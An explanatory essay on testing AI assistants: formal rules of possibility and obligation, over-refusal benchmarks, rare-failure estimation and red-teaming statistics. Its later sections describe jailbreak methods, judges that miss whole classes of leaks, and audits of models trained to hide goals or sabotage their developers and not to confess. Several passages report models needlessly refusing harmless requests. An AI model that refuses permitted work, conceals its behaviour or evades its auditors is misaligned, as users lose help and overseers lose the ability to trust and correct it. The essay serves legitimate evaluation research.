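Lamport nevertheless thinks that possibility is the wrong thing to ask of a system. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, he argues that nobody cares whether a system might produce the correct answer. People want it to produce an answer eventually, and never a wrong one. Customers of a cash machine, for example, need it to pay out if they press the right buttons. Some would require only that customers be able to withdraw money, but Lamport observes that even someone without an account could get money from the machine if a medium-sized meteorite hit it.

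This is good advice for the shop. The shop could require the assistant to issue a refund within five minutes if a customer asks for one, reports a damaged item and gives a valid order number. A single log can show that the assistant broke this rule, but no log could show that it broke a rule that only requires a refund to be an open option.

The advice also works for many options where the user makes the choice. *Specification and Refinement of Access Control* (Méry and Merz) describes a bank whose clients have the right to make extra payments on their loans, within a limit, and treats this right as a claim about what the system can do next. The bank can have a duty to accept an extra payment within the limit when a client offers one, but a rule that extra payments must happen would be absurd, since clients may not want to make any.

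The duty still assumes that the client can make the offer. A real customer's ability to press a button needs no proof, but engineers usually reason about a mathematical model of the customer and the machine together. If the customer in the model can never press the button, the machine satisfies every rule that begins "if the customer presses the button", even though the model is wrong. Lamport says he understood this after learning that Bob Kurshan, whom he considered very reasonable, regularly used a model checker to verify possibilities. He accepts possibility proofs as sanity checks on models, particularly for events that the system can't prevent. Another of his examples is that time must always be able to advance in a model with clocks. Testers who simulate customers need a similar check, because an assistant will pass any test of its duty to refund if none of the simulated customers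 has a valid order number.

Some options can't be turned into duties. Runde, Haugen and Stølen (2007), in *Refining UML interactions with underspecification and nondeterminism*, give the example of a coin toss, for which heads and tails must both be possible. No request from the user should make heads compulsory. They add that secrecy can depend on a system keeping several behaviours possible, so that an observer can't infer what is happening inside it. Discretion is another case. Méry and Merz mention that a bank could accept payments above the agreed limit if it chose to. Similarly, a shop might want its assistant to refund some customers who have lost their order numbers, but be unable to say in advance which ones, so it needs the refund to be an option rather than a duty.

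### How a correct refinement can remove an option

Developers often begin with a loose specification and replace it in stages with more detailed ones. A version *refines* the previous one, as the term is usually defined, if the previous one allowed everything the new one does. This preserves every prohibition, but it can silently remove an option someone relied on. Lamport says researchers in process algebra, a family of formal languages for interacting systems, usually rule out systems that do nothing by requiring the implementation to allow all the same behaviours as the specification.

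Méry and Merz show how a sensible change to their example of a bank can remove an option. In the first version, an extra payment is a single step, and the client's right means that this step is possible whenever the payment is within the limit. In the second version, the client applies and the bank approves or rejects the application. Approval counts as the old payment step, and applications and rejections change nothing that the first version recorded, so the second version is a correct refinement. Every prohibition and obligation survives, but a client who is within the limit can no longer pay without the bank's approval. Even a bank that never approved an application would meet the refinement conditions, because nothing in the first version required an extra payment to happen.

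One remedy would be to require that the payment itself be possible whenever the client has the right to make it. Méry and Merz reject this as too strict, since it would rule out any application procedure. They instead divide the right in two. The client must be able to apply, and the bank must then eventually approve the application unless the right lapses first. The exception covers clients who apply for two payments that are each within the limit but together exceed it. Once the bank has approved one, it may reject the other.

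*Events, permissions, and obligations . . . and their refinement*, an earlier set of slides (Merz, 2004), applies the same idea to new loans. A client may ask for a loan, and the bank must then approve it if the risk is low or medium. A clerk can approve a low-risk loan, but a medium-risk one needs a manager. In both examples, the repaired option is much like the rule Lamport recommended, with a request that the user can make and a duty that follows from it. If the bank adds a deadline, a log can show that it has failed in that duty.

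Specifications are also ambiguous when they list alternatives without explaining why. If the shop writes that the assistant "offers a refund or a replacement", a developer may conclude that an assistant offering only replacements meets the specification. Runde and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the "alt" operator of UML, a standard notation for software design. Their approach, STAIRS, splits the operator in two. The implementer may keep just one of the alternatives joined by *alt*, because they serve the same purpose, but must keep all of those joined by *xalt*.

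They illustrate the difference with a network that carries a message through either node N1 or node N2. Messages that go through N2 continue through either N3 or N4. The designers want two separate routes because this makes the network more robust and harder to attack, so the choice between N1 and N2 is an xalt. They don't care how messages continue from N2, so that choice is an alt. A developer may leave out N4 but not N1. Formally, alt puts its alternatives into one group of acceptable traces, while xalt creates a group for each. A refinement may shrink a group, but every group must have a counterpart in the new version.

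Solhaug and Stølen avoid losing permissions in another way, by refining the policy instead of the system. A refined permission can apply in more situations or be fulfilled by fewer acts. For example, the shop could replace "after a complaint with an order number, a refund or a voucher must be open" with "after any complaint, a refund must be open". Every assistant that meets the second rule also meets the first. This guarantee covers only changes to the rules, so if the shop later removes some of the assistant's behaviours, it has to check the permissions again.

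AI developers remove behaviours when they add filters or train a model to refuse more requests. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for the classifiers that screen uses of Claude Fable 5.1, because the model's cyber capabilities had increased. It expected the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. They raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

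### Benchmarks of harmless requests

Developers can test for lost options of this kind with a benchmark of requests that a model should answer. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, consists largely of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be typical. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2024, has many more prompts in sensitive categories.

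*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) shows how researchers now test for needless refusal. It gave each model 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then labelled each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The score is the share of replies with either refusal label, averaged over the two benchmarks. Since the benchmarks count equally, one XSTest prompt has about four and a half times the weight of one OR-Bench prompt.

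General benchmarks can fail to show that a defence causes needless refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. Two existing defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, kept needless refusals below 1% on average across tests of science questions, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, however, the refusal rate rose from 12.22% without a defence to 20.56% with Self-Reminder and 28.33% with RPO. With the paper's own defence, it was 15.56%.

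People now learn less about the strongest models from the older benchmarks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 5,914 harmless prompts pooled from several collections, along with controversial and harmful ones. It describes the classic collections as close to saturated, so they leave little room to tell models apart.

Developers' own figures can also be very low. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, Anthropic measured refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's rate was among the lowest of any recent model.

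A model can score perfectly on such a benchmark by never refusing anything. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, therefore has a separate set of 15 prompts that a model should refuse. Each model receives these prompts five times, and by the benchmark's standard a well-aligned model refuses at least 95% of the time. According to the paper's title, refusal rates misrank frontier models. This could happen because a low rate may reflect either good judgement about which requests are harmless or a reluctance to refuse at all.

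Refusals of malicious and harmless requests can also rise together. In June 2026, Anthropic reported how Sonnet 5 handled cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones.

### What a refusal, an answer and a rate show

If a developer claims that its model never refuses an allowed request, a single refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program refutes the claim, because a ban on needless refusals is a prohibition. This holds only if the developer's rules allow the request, either expressly or by not forbidding it. A benchmark author's opinion that the request is harmless isn't enough to show that the rules allow it.

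The refusal doesn't show that the model will always withhold the explanation, even when given exactly the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran prompts with five different random seeds. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance at temperature zero, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1.0. The judge caused some of these switches, including at least 9 of the 81 counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero.

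The user can also reply. According to the LessWrong commentary, Opus 4.5's rate is acceptable partly because Claude has traditionally let people persuade it to reverse a mistaken refusal. If the user succeeds, the conversation has a continuation that includes the help, which is enough to satisfy Solhaug and Stølen's definition. A benchmark that stops after the first reply records only the refusal. The first refusal is still a problem for many users, since they may give up or go elsewhere.

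If the model answers instead, the answer proves that the option is open for that prompt in that configuration, but not that the model will answer the next person who asks, or a similar question about a different program. An answer from the bare model also doesn't show that the option is open in a product with a filter in front of the model. Somebody also has to check that the reply contains the help, because a polite reply can avoid the question, which is why the OR-Bench labels include indirect refusals.

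Judges disagree about such matters. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, two GPT models agreed on how to classify 92.0% of 2,490 prompts from the pool of refusals. Two models from different developers agreed on only 75.9% of 399 selected items, although these may have been harder to classify. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, also uses two judges from different model families and examines where they disagree. It warns that results depend heavily on the choice of judge, the benchmark's design, the mix of prompts and the setting in which people use the model.

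Very different situations can produce the same refusal rate. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 harmless prompts once each and gets 10 refusals, a rate of 1%. The model might refuse every prompt 1% of the time, in which case all 1,000 options are open. Or it might always answer 990 of the prompts and never answer the other 10. The tester can learn more by trying the 10 refused prompts four more times each. The expected number of refusals among the 40 new replies is 0.4 in the first case and 40 in the second. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* includes a second round like this, with four new conversations for each refused item outside the harmful group. Five refusals out of five don't prove that the model would refuse a sixth time, but the tester can use them to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often it answers.

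An average refusal rate can also hide differences between topics. Opus 4.5's needless refusals were mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The rate of 0.23% across all harmless requests may therefore be of little use to someone who trains customs officers to recognize chemical weapons, because most of their questions fall in one of those areas.

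## Models that answer at random: testing rates instead of possibilities

A language model that has refused a prompt five times out of five might still answer it on the sixth try. If the model picks its words at random without ruling any out, every possible response has some chance of appearing. Rules about what such a model can say or never says therefore cannot separate a good model from a bad one, so testers need rules about how often it gives a particular kind of response.

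### Every text has some probability

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The formula uses the exponential function, which is always greater than zero, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply as a product. For a reply s that consists of the tokens s1, s2, ..., sn, it is

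P(s) = P(s1) × P(s2 after s1) × ... × P(sn after s1, ..., sn−1),

where every factor also depends on the prompt. Since all the factors are positive, so is the product. If each token of a 20-token reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the reply has a probability of 1 in 10 to the power 60. Nobody will ever see it, but the model can produce it. For any finite text s that fits the model's length limit, "the model never says s" is false and "the model can say s" is true, before anybody has run a test.

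The set S of possible conversations is then the same for every such model with the same vocabulary and length limit, including one that picks its tokens blindly. As far as text is concerned, each of them is the chaos system. Each breaks the shop's address rule, because it can write out any address, and each can write a birthday poem in Welsh. A model that picks blindly from 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 50-token poem about once in 10 to the power 250 attempts, which is no use to a customer. (Limits outside the model, such as the payment system's cap on refunds, still hold.)

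Many products discard the least probable tokens. With *top-k* sampling, the program chooses among only the k most probable tokens at each step. With *top-p* sampling, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%. The discarded tokens cannot be chosen, so some replies to a given prompt become impossible. Which tokens are discarded depends on the text so far, so a reply that is impossible after one prompt may be possible after another. Rounding can also remove tokens. In the common 32-bit number format, for example, any probability much smaller than 10 to the power −45 becomes zero. A shop should not rely on rounding to rule out a reply, because a change of number format could make that reply possible.

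A harmful reply that a model rarely gives can still be likely enough to appear in repeated tries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and had 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

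A judge model decided which replies were harmful. Because it checked 10,000 replies per request, false alarms may account for some of the increase. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rare, at least on that model's replies.

### From "never" to "at most"

A useful rule for such a model requires the probability of a forbidden act to be at most p, or the probability of an open option to be at least q. The shop might require that at most one conversation in a million reveals another customer's address. It might also require that customers who have lost their order numbers get a refund at least 5% of the time, since it wanted the assistant to use some discretion with them. These probabilities depend on both which conversations customers start and which tokens the model randomly picks.

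A single trace can no longer settle either rule. One leak does not refute "at most one in a million", because that rule allows a few leaks, and one refund does not prove "at least 5%". But traces in which the act doesn't occur now count as evidence too. A long run of refusals would be surprising if customers had a 5% chance of a refund each time, so it is evidence against that rule, whereas no number of refusals could count against the plain requirement that a refund be possible.

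Each kind of rule can now be restated as the other, because "at least 5% of these conversations contain a refund" and "at most 95% of them lack one" are the same claim. Testers can support or reject either kind, but an unlucky sample can always mislead them, so they state a *confidence level*. If a tester rejects a claim with 95% confidence, their method would reject a true claim at most 5% of the time.

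### Counterexamples that consist of many traces

A *probabilistic model checker* calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state, using a model that includes the probability of every step. When the result is above the permitted limit, the user will want a counterexample. One run is enough to show that a system breaks an ordinary rule about single runs. For a limit on probability, *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) describes a counterexample as a finite set of finite runs that all show the behaviour in question and whose combined probability exceeds the limit.

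Suppose the limit on leaks is 1%, and the checker finds three ways in which the assistant can leak an address. A user poses as a courier (probability 0.6%), as a neighbour (0.3%) or as someone sending a gift (0.2%). Any one or two of these traces would be within the limit. All three add up to 1.1%, so together they prove that the assistant breaks the rule. (None of the traces may be the beginning of another, or the sum would count some conversations twice.)

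Such a set can be very large. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of leaking an address each time a customer asks, and the customer keeps asking until it does. The chance that the leak comes on the first request is 1%, on the second 0.99%, and so on, so it takes 299 traces to show that the total exceeds 95%. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) analyses a loop of this kind and points out that, for some violations, no finite set is enough. If the rule here were that the probability of a leak must be below 100%, the assistant would break it, since the customer is certain to get the address eventually, but any finite list of traces would add up to less than 100%.

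Long lists of traces are also hard to learn from. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) notes that many traces have very low probabilities and that they can be extremely similar, so it groups similar ones. The tool in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) instead looks for the smallest part of the system's description that is enough to break the limit.

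Anyone who knows the probabilities can also prove that an option is too rare. If the probabilities of the conversations in which the assistant declines add up to 96%, a refund has a probability of at most 4%, so the assistant fails a requirement of at least 5%. In principle, someone with access to a model's token probabilities could do this sum for the replies to a given prompt. This is feasible for one-word answers, but longer replies are too numerous and each is too improbable. Even if every token has a probability of 80%, a 200-token reply has a probability of less than 1 in 10 to the power 19.

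### What a clean record shows

A black-box tester sees traces without their probabilities and has to estimate rates by counting. Suppose the tester has n conversations with the assistant and finds no leak. If the conversations are independent and each has the same probability r of a leak, all n are clean with a probability of (1 − r)^n. The tester can work out the value of r at which this falls to 5%:

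(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3

r ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would have a probability below 5%, so the tester can reject all such rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Clean conversations | Upper bound on the leak rate (95% confidence) | Leaks in a million conversations at that rate |
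|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand conversations without a leak are compatible with a rate of 3,000 leaks per million conversations. To support its limit of one in a million, the shop needs about three million conversations without a leak, or about 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

The true rate may be far below the bound. The probability that the rate is below the bound depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, so the 95% is not that probability. The calculation does not apply if the conversations influence each other, as some of AISI's runs did.

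A single leak is stronger evidence when the tester ran fewer conversations. If the limit is one leak per million conversations, an assistant exactly at the limit has about a 0.1% chance of leaking in a test of 1,000, so one leak in that test is strong evidence that the assistant exceeds the limit. In a test of a million conversations, an assistant at the limit has a 63% chance of leaking at least once, so one leak is no evidence that the limit was exceeded. The log of a leak is therefore of little use without the number of clean conversations, although the log alone would show a violation of the rule "never reveal an address".

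Now suppose the tester poses as 100 customers who have lost their order numbers, and the assistant refuses them all. If it gave refunds 5% of the time, this would happen with a probability of

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

The tester can reject the claim that the assistant meets the 5% requirement. Fifty-nine refusals in a row would have been enough to reject it with 95% confidence.

If one of the 100 customers gets a refund, the tester can still reject the claim, because a rate of 5% would produce at most one refund only 3.7% of the time. The log of that refund would have proved that a refund is possible, but here it is part of a record showing that refunds are too rare. To support the 5% requirement with the same confidence, the tester would need at least 10 refunds. With two to nine, the test is inconclusive and the tester has to run more conversations.

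### A judge that misses leaks

False alarms can refute a prohibition wrongly. When testers estimate a rate from a clean record, the more dangerous mistake is to overlook a leak. If the judge catches a share c of all leaks, leaks that it flags occur at a rate of c × r, and the rule of three limits only that rate. The bound on r itself is

r ≈ 3/(c × n).

With 1,000 unflagged conversations, a judge that catches 80% of leaks gives a bound of 0.375% instead of 0.3%, and one that catches half gives 0.6%. The loss is modest, and the shop can estimate c, the share of leaks the judge catches, by mixing known leaks into the conversations and counting how many it finds.

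It is much worse if the judge misses a whole class of leaks. Suppose it checks for house numbers in digits and misses addresses written out in words. Then c is zero for that kind of leak, and even a billion unflagged conversations put no limit on how often it happens. The shop's planted leaks will reveal the problem only if they include such an address. Angell and colleagues raise the related concern that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that a language model used as a judge does not detect.

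### When the test conversations differ from real ones

The bound applies to the mix of conversations that the tester sampled. Suppose the assistant leaks to 20% of users who pose as couriers and to nobody else. If one user in 10,000 tries this, 20 conversations in a million contain a leak. If somebody posts the trick online and one user in 100 tries it, 2,000 do. The assistant has not changed at all. A test of 1,000 conversations from before the post would have had only about a 10% chance of including even one fake courier. (A tester who searches for prompts that cause leaks has the opposite problem, because the share of successes in the search is not a rate for ordinary use.)

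Small differences in wording can matter as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one request about making somebody feel inferior, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for the most effective rewording.

One remedy is to draw the test inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model was released, they ran the same checks on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million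 conversations from four releases.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not beat the guess that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which a developer most needs to know about.

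The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved, and less from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the rest of the system is unrealistic. The study also compared successive models in one series, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a new ability changed how people use the product.

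### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A widely used model answers far more than 200,000 messages every day. To forecast rarer failures, testers can measure how close each test prompt came to causing one, instead of recording only that it did not.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted reply. They use the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. The prediction relies on a result from the statistics of extremes, which is that for many distributions the logarithm of the highest probability approaches zero in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

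For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10 to the power −8 of causing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10 to the power −6. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its previous value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be −4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about −3.4 for 100,000. Although nobody has seen a failure yet, the worst prompt in 100,000 would then cause one about once in 2,400 attempts.

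Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the numbers of prompts they tried. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

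A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be narrow enough for a developer to judge whether to expect a failure next week or never. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half its attempts.

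Forecasts like these assume that the pattern among the ten most dangerous prompts continues among prompts nobody has tried, an assumption the rule of three does not need. Both methods also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. The largest sets in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

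Angell and colleagues avoided relying on one particular sentence. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply to correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, *importance sampling*, matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, among which plain sampling would usually find no harmful ones. It requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

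When a method estimates the probability of a rare event as zero, the estimate may be wrong. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimation methods on very small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for texts that trigger the event often found none and returned zero, although the event was possible. Another method tended to overestimate the probability, which a cautious developer might prefer.

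In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often closed models show rare behaviours, such as excessively long replies. They start with random prompts, keep those that led to the longest replies, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and after three stages 30% of the replies are over the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%. The method needed as few as 200 replies and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a mathematical procedure assembles the prompts from another model's tokens, so they are not samples of what people type. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

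### Behaviour that nobody has seen yet

All these methods require the tester to know which failure to look for, but software testers can estimate how much behaviour of any kind they have missed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that fuzz testing resembles how ecologists count species. Each generated input is like a trapped animal, and the program's behaviour on that input is its species. If new inputs keep producing new behaviours, there are probably many more that the tester hasn't seen.

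*STADS* (2018) uses an estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The probability that the next input will show a new kind of behaviour is roughly

the number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ the number of inputs so far.

Suppose the shop sorts 1,000 conversations by what the assistant did, and four kinds of behaviour occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of behaviour is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, because only those four conversations would have shown something new to someone who had already seen the other 999. The shop can therefore expect to wait about 250 conversations to see a new kind.

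If none of the 1,000 conversations contained a leak, a leak would be a new kind of behaviour, so the estimated 0.4% chance of something new in the next conversation is also an estimated upper limit on the chance of a leak. For leaks alone, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3% with a stated confidence level. The species estimate also covers failures the shop has never thought of, but it depends on how finely the shop sorts the conversations. If every different wording counts as a new kind, nearly every conversation is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If the shop uses only a few broad kinds, it may find none that occurs exactly once, and the estimate is then a misleading zero.

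Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies from real use of GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies would almost certainly appear ten times or more. The audit found no new kind, so under these assumptions they could conclude with 95% confidence that none was that common. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower, but it applies only when an audit looks for a known failure and catches every case.

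The conclusion depends mostly on how good the audit is. The evidence for the audit's quality is a retrospective check, which found that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, this is one fairly common behaviour, so it is only limited evidence that the audit would detect others.

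## What red-teaming shows when it finds a failure and when it does not

Williams and colleagues audited conversations that users had started for their own reasons. Testers can also search deliberately for a trace that breaks a prohibition, which would be a counterexample to it. AI developers call this search *red-teaming*. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) follows the practice from military war games through computer security to AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, describes it as imitating real attacks on a whole product, which goes further than benchmarking the model inside it.

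### A search for the worst case

Suppose the shop hires a red team to get another customer's address out of its assistant, and the team succeeds after 4,000 conversations without a leak. A valid log of the leak still refutes the address rule for the version of the assistant that the team attacked, even if no ordinary customer would write anything like the message that worked.

If the team finds no leaks all week, the shop can't use the rule of three on the 4,000 clean conversations to claim a leak rate below 0.075%. The rule requires a random sample of the conversations whose leak rate is being estimated, and the team wrote its messages because they looked likely to cause a leak. The rate among real customers may be far lower, since hardly any of them are trying to get an address. It could also be higher, if the assistant leaks in response to some innocent question that the team thought too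 dull to try.

Scores on hard prompts have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its most challenging prompts do not represent error rates in average traffic, because OpenAI built the prompt set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

Choosing prompts in this way can also distort comparisons between models. For one of its tests, OpenAI collected prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse on these prompts than Astra, which OpenAI says is to be expected. Astra may therefore lead partly because the prompts were not written to attack it. A second test is fairer in this respect because its attackers react to Astra's own replies. For that test, OpenAI reports success by attacker budget, and a model passes a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n. A model with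 an independent 99% chance of withstanding each attempt would pass a budget of 100 only 37% of the time.

### What a failed search is worth

A clean week is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the assistant has a flaw through which somebody could extract an address. Let d be the search's *detection power*, the probability that it finds the flaw if there is one. The team can come back with nothing because there is a flaw and it missed it, which has probability p × (1 − d), or because there is no flaw, which has probability 1 − p. Assuming that the judge raises no false alarms, the probability of a flaw after a clean search is

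p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p).

If the shop initially puts the probability of a leak at 50% and the search has a power of 0.8, the probability after the search finds nothing is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. If the power is only 0.2, the probability is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. Both teams would report "we found no leak", but the second team's result barely lowers the shop's estimate.

| Probability of a flaw before the search | After a clean search with power 0.2 | With power 0.8 | With power 0.95 |
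|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% | 31% |

The starting probability of a flaw matters as much as the power of the search. For AI models facing determined attackers, 50% is probably too low. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Someone who starts at 90% because of that record should still think a flaw more likely than not after a clean search with a power of 0.8.

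A single figure for power also hides that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance of no flaw, a 25% chance of an easy flaw that the team would find nine times out of ten, and a 25% chance of a hard one that it would find one time in ten. The average power is 0.5, so a clean search lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 33%. If there is a flaw, there is now a 90% chance that it is the hard one. If the same team repeats the search and again finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls only to 29%, not the 20% we would get by wrongly assuming that the second search also had a power of 0.5. The shop would do better to hire a different team with different methods.

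*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) gives evidence that the failures a test finds depend on its methods. The study used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. The two models resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all of those in one family, which used fixed disguises. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' replies. A tester who had used only the fixed attacks could have reported almost no failures.

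### Measuring power with planted flaws

A red team cannot tell from its record how likely it is to find a flaw, because it does not know what it missed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* poses the problem as "Did our audit catch everything?" One answer is to have someone else plant a known flaw and see whether the auditors find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind game of this kind, in which three of four teams discovered the objective that researchers had trained into a model. But human auditors cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so such a game yields only four results.

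In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat the game as often as necessary. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

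An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of the additional tools, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to hide it. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A clean search would lower a 50% suspicion to 30% if d were the best tool's 58%, and to 44% if d were the hardest group's 22%.

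Some tools helped the agent find different flaws, but not more of them. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. With the transcripts, it recognized models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it recognized models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Someone with time for two searches might therefore learn more by running one with the transcripts and one without than by running the more successful kind twice.

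Every run in AuditBench ended with ten guesses, and every model had a planted flaw, so the study does not show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. This limits the use of its figures in the form of Bayes' rule above, which assumes no false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A human auditor at Anthropic was given two hours, about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor, and five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of those three and below 50% for each of the other two.

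A method with a power of only 37% would catch all three saboteurs 5% of the time, so catching all three does not establish a power of 1. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide what they were doing. Without the human, the automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of them. The auditor had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but averaging the scores across thousands of transcripts obscured it.

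Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and recognizable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerged in ordinary training could be more diffuse. They also warn that a benchmark built around one way of planting flaws risks creating false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases. Both studies tested searches for hidden behaviour, so neither shows how likely a search for jailbreaks is to find one that exists.

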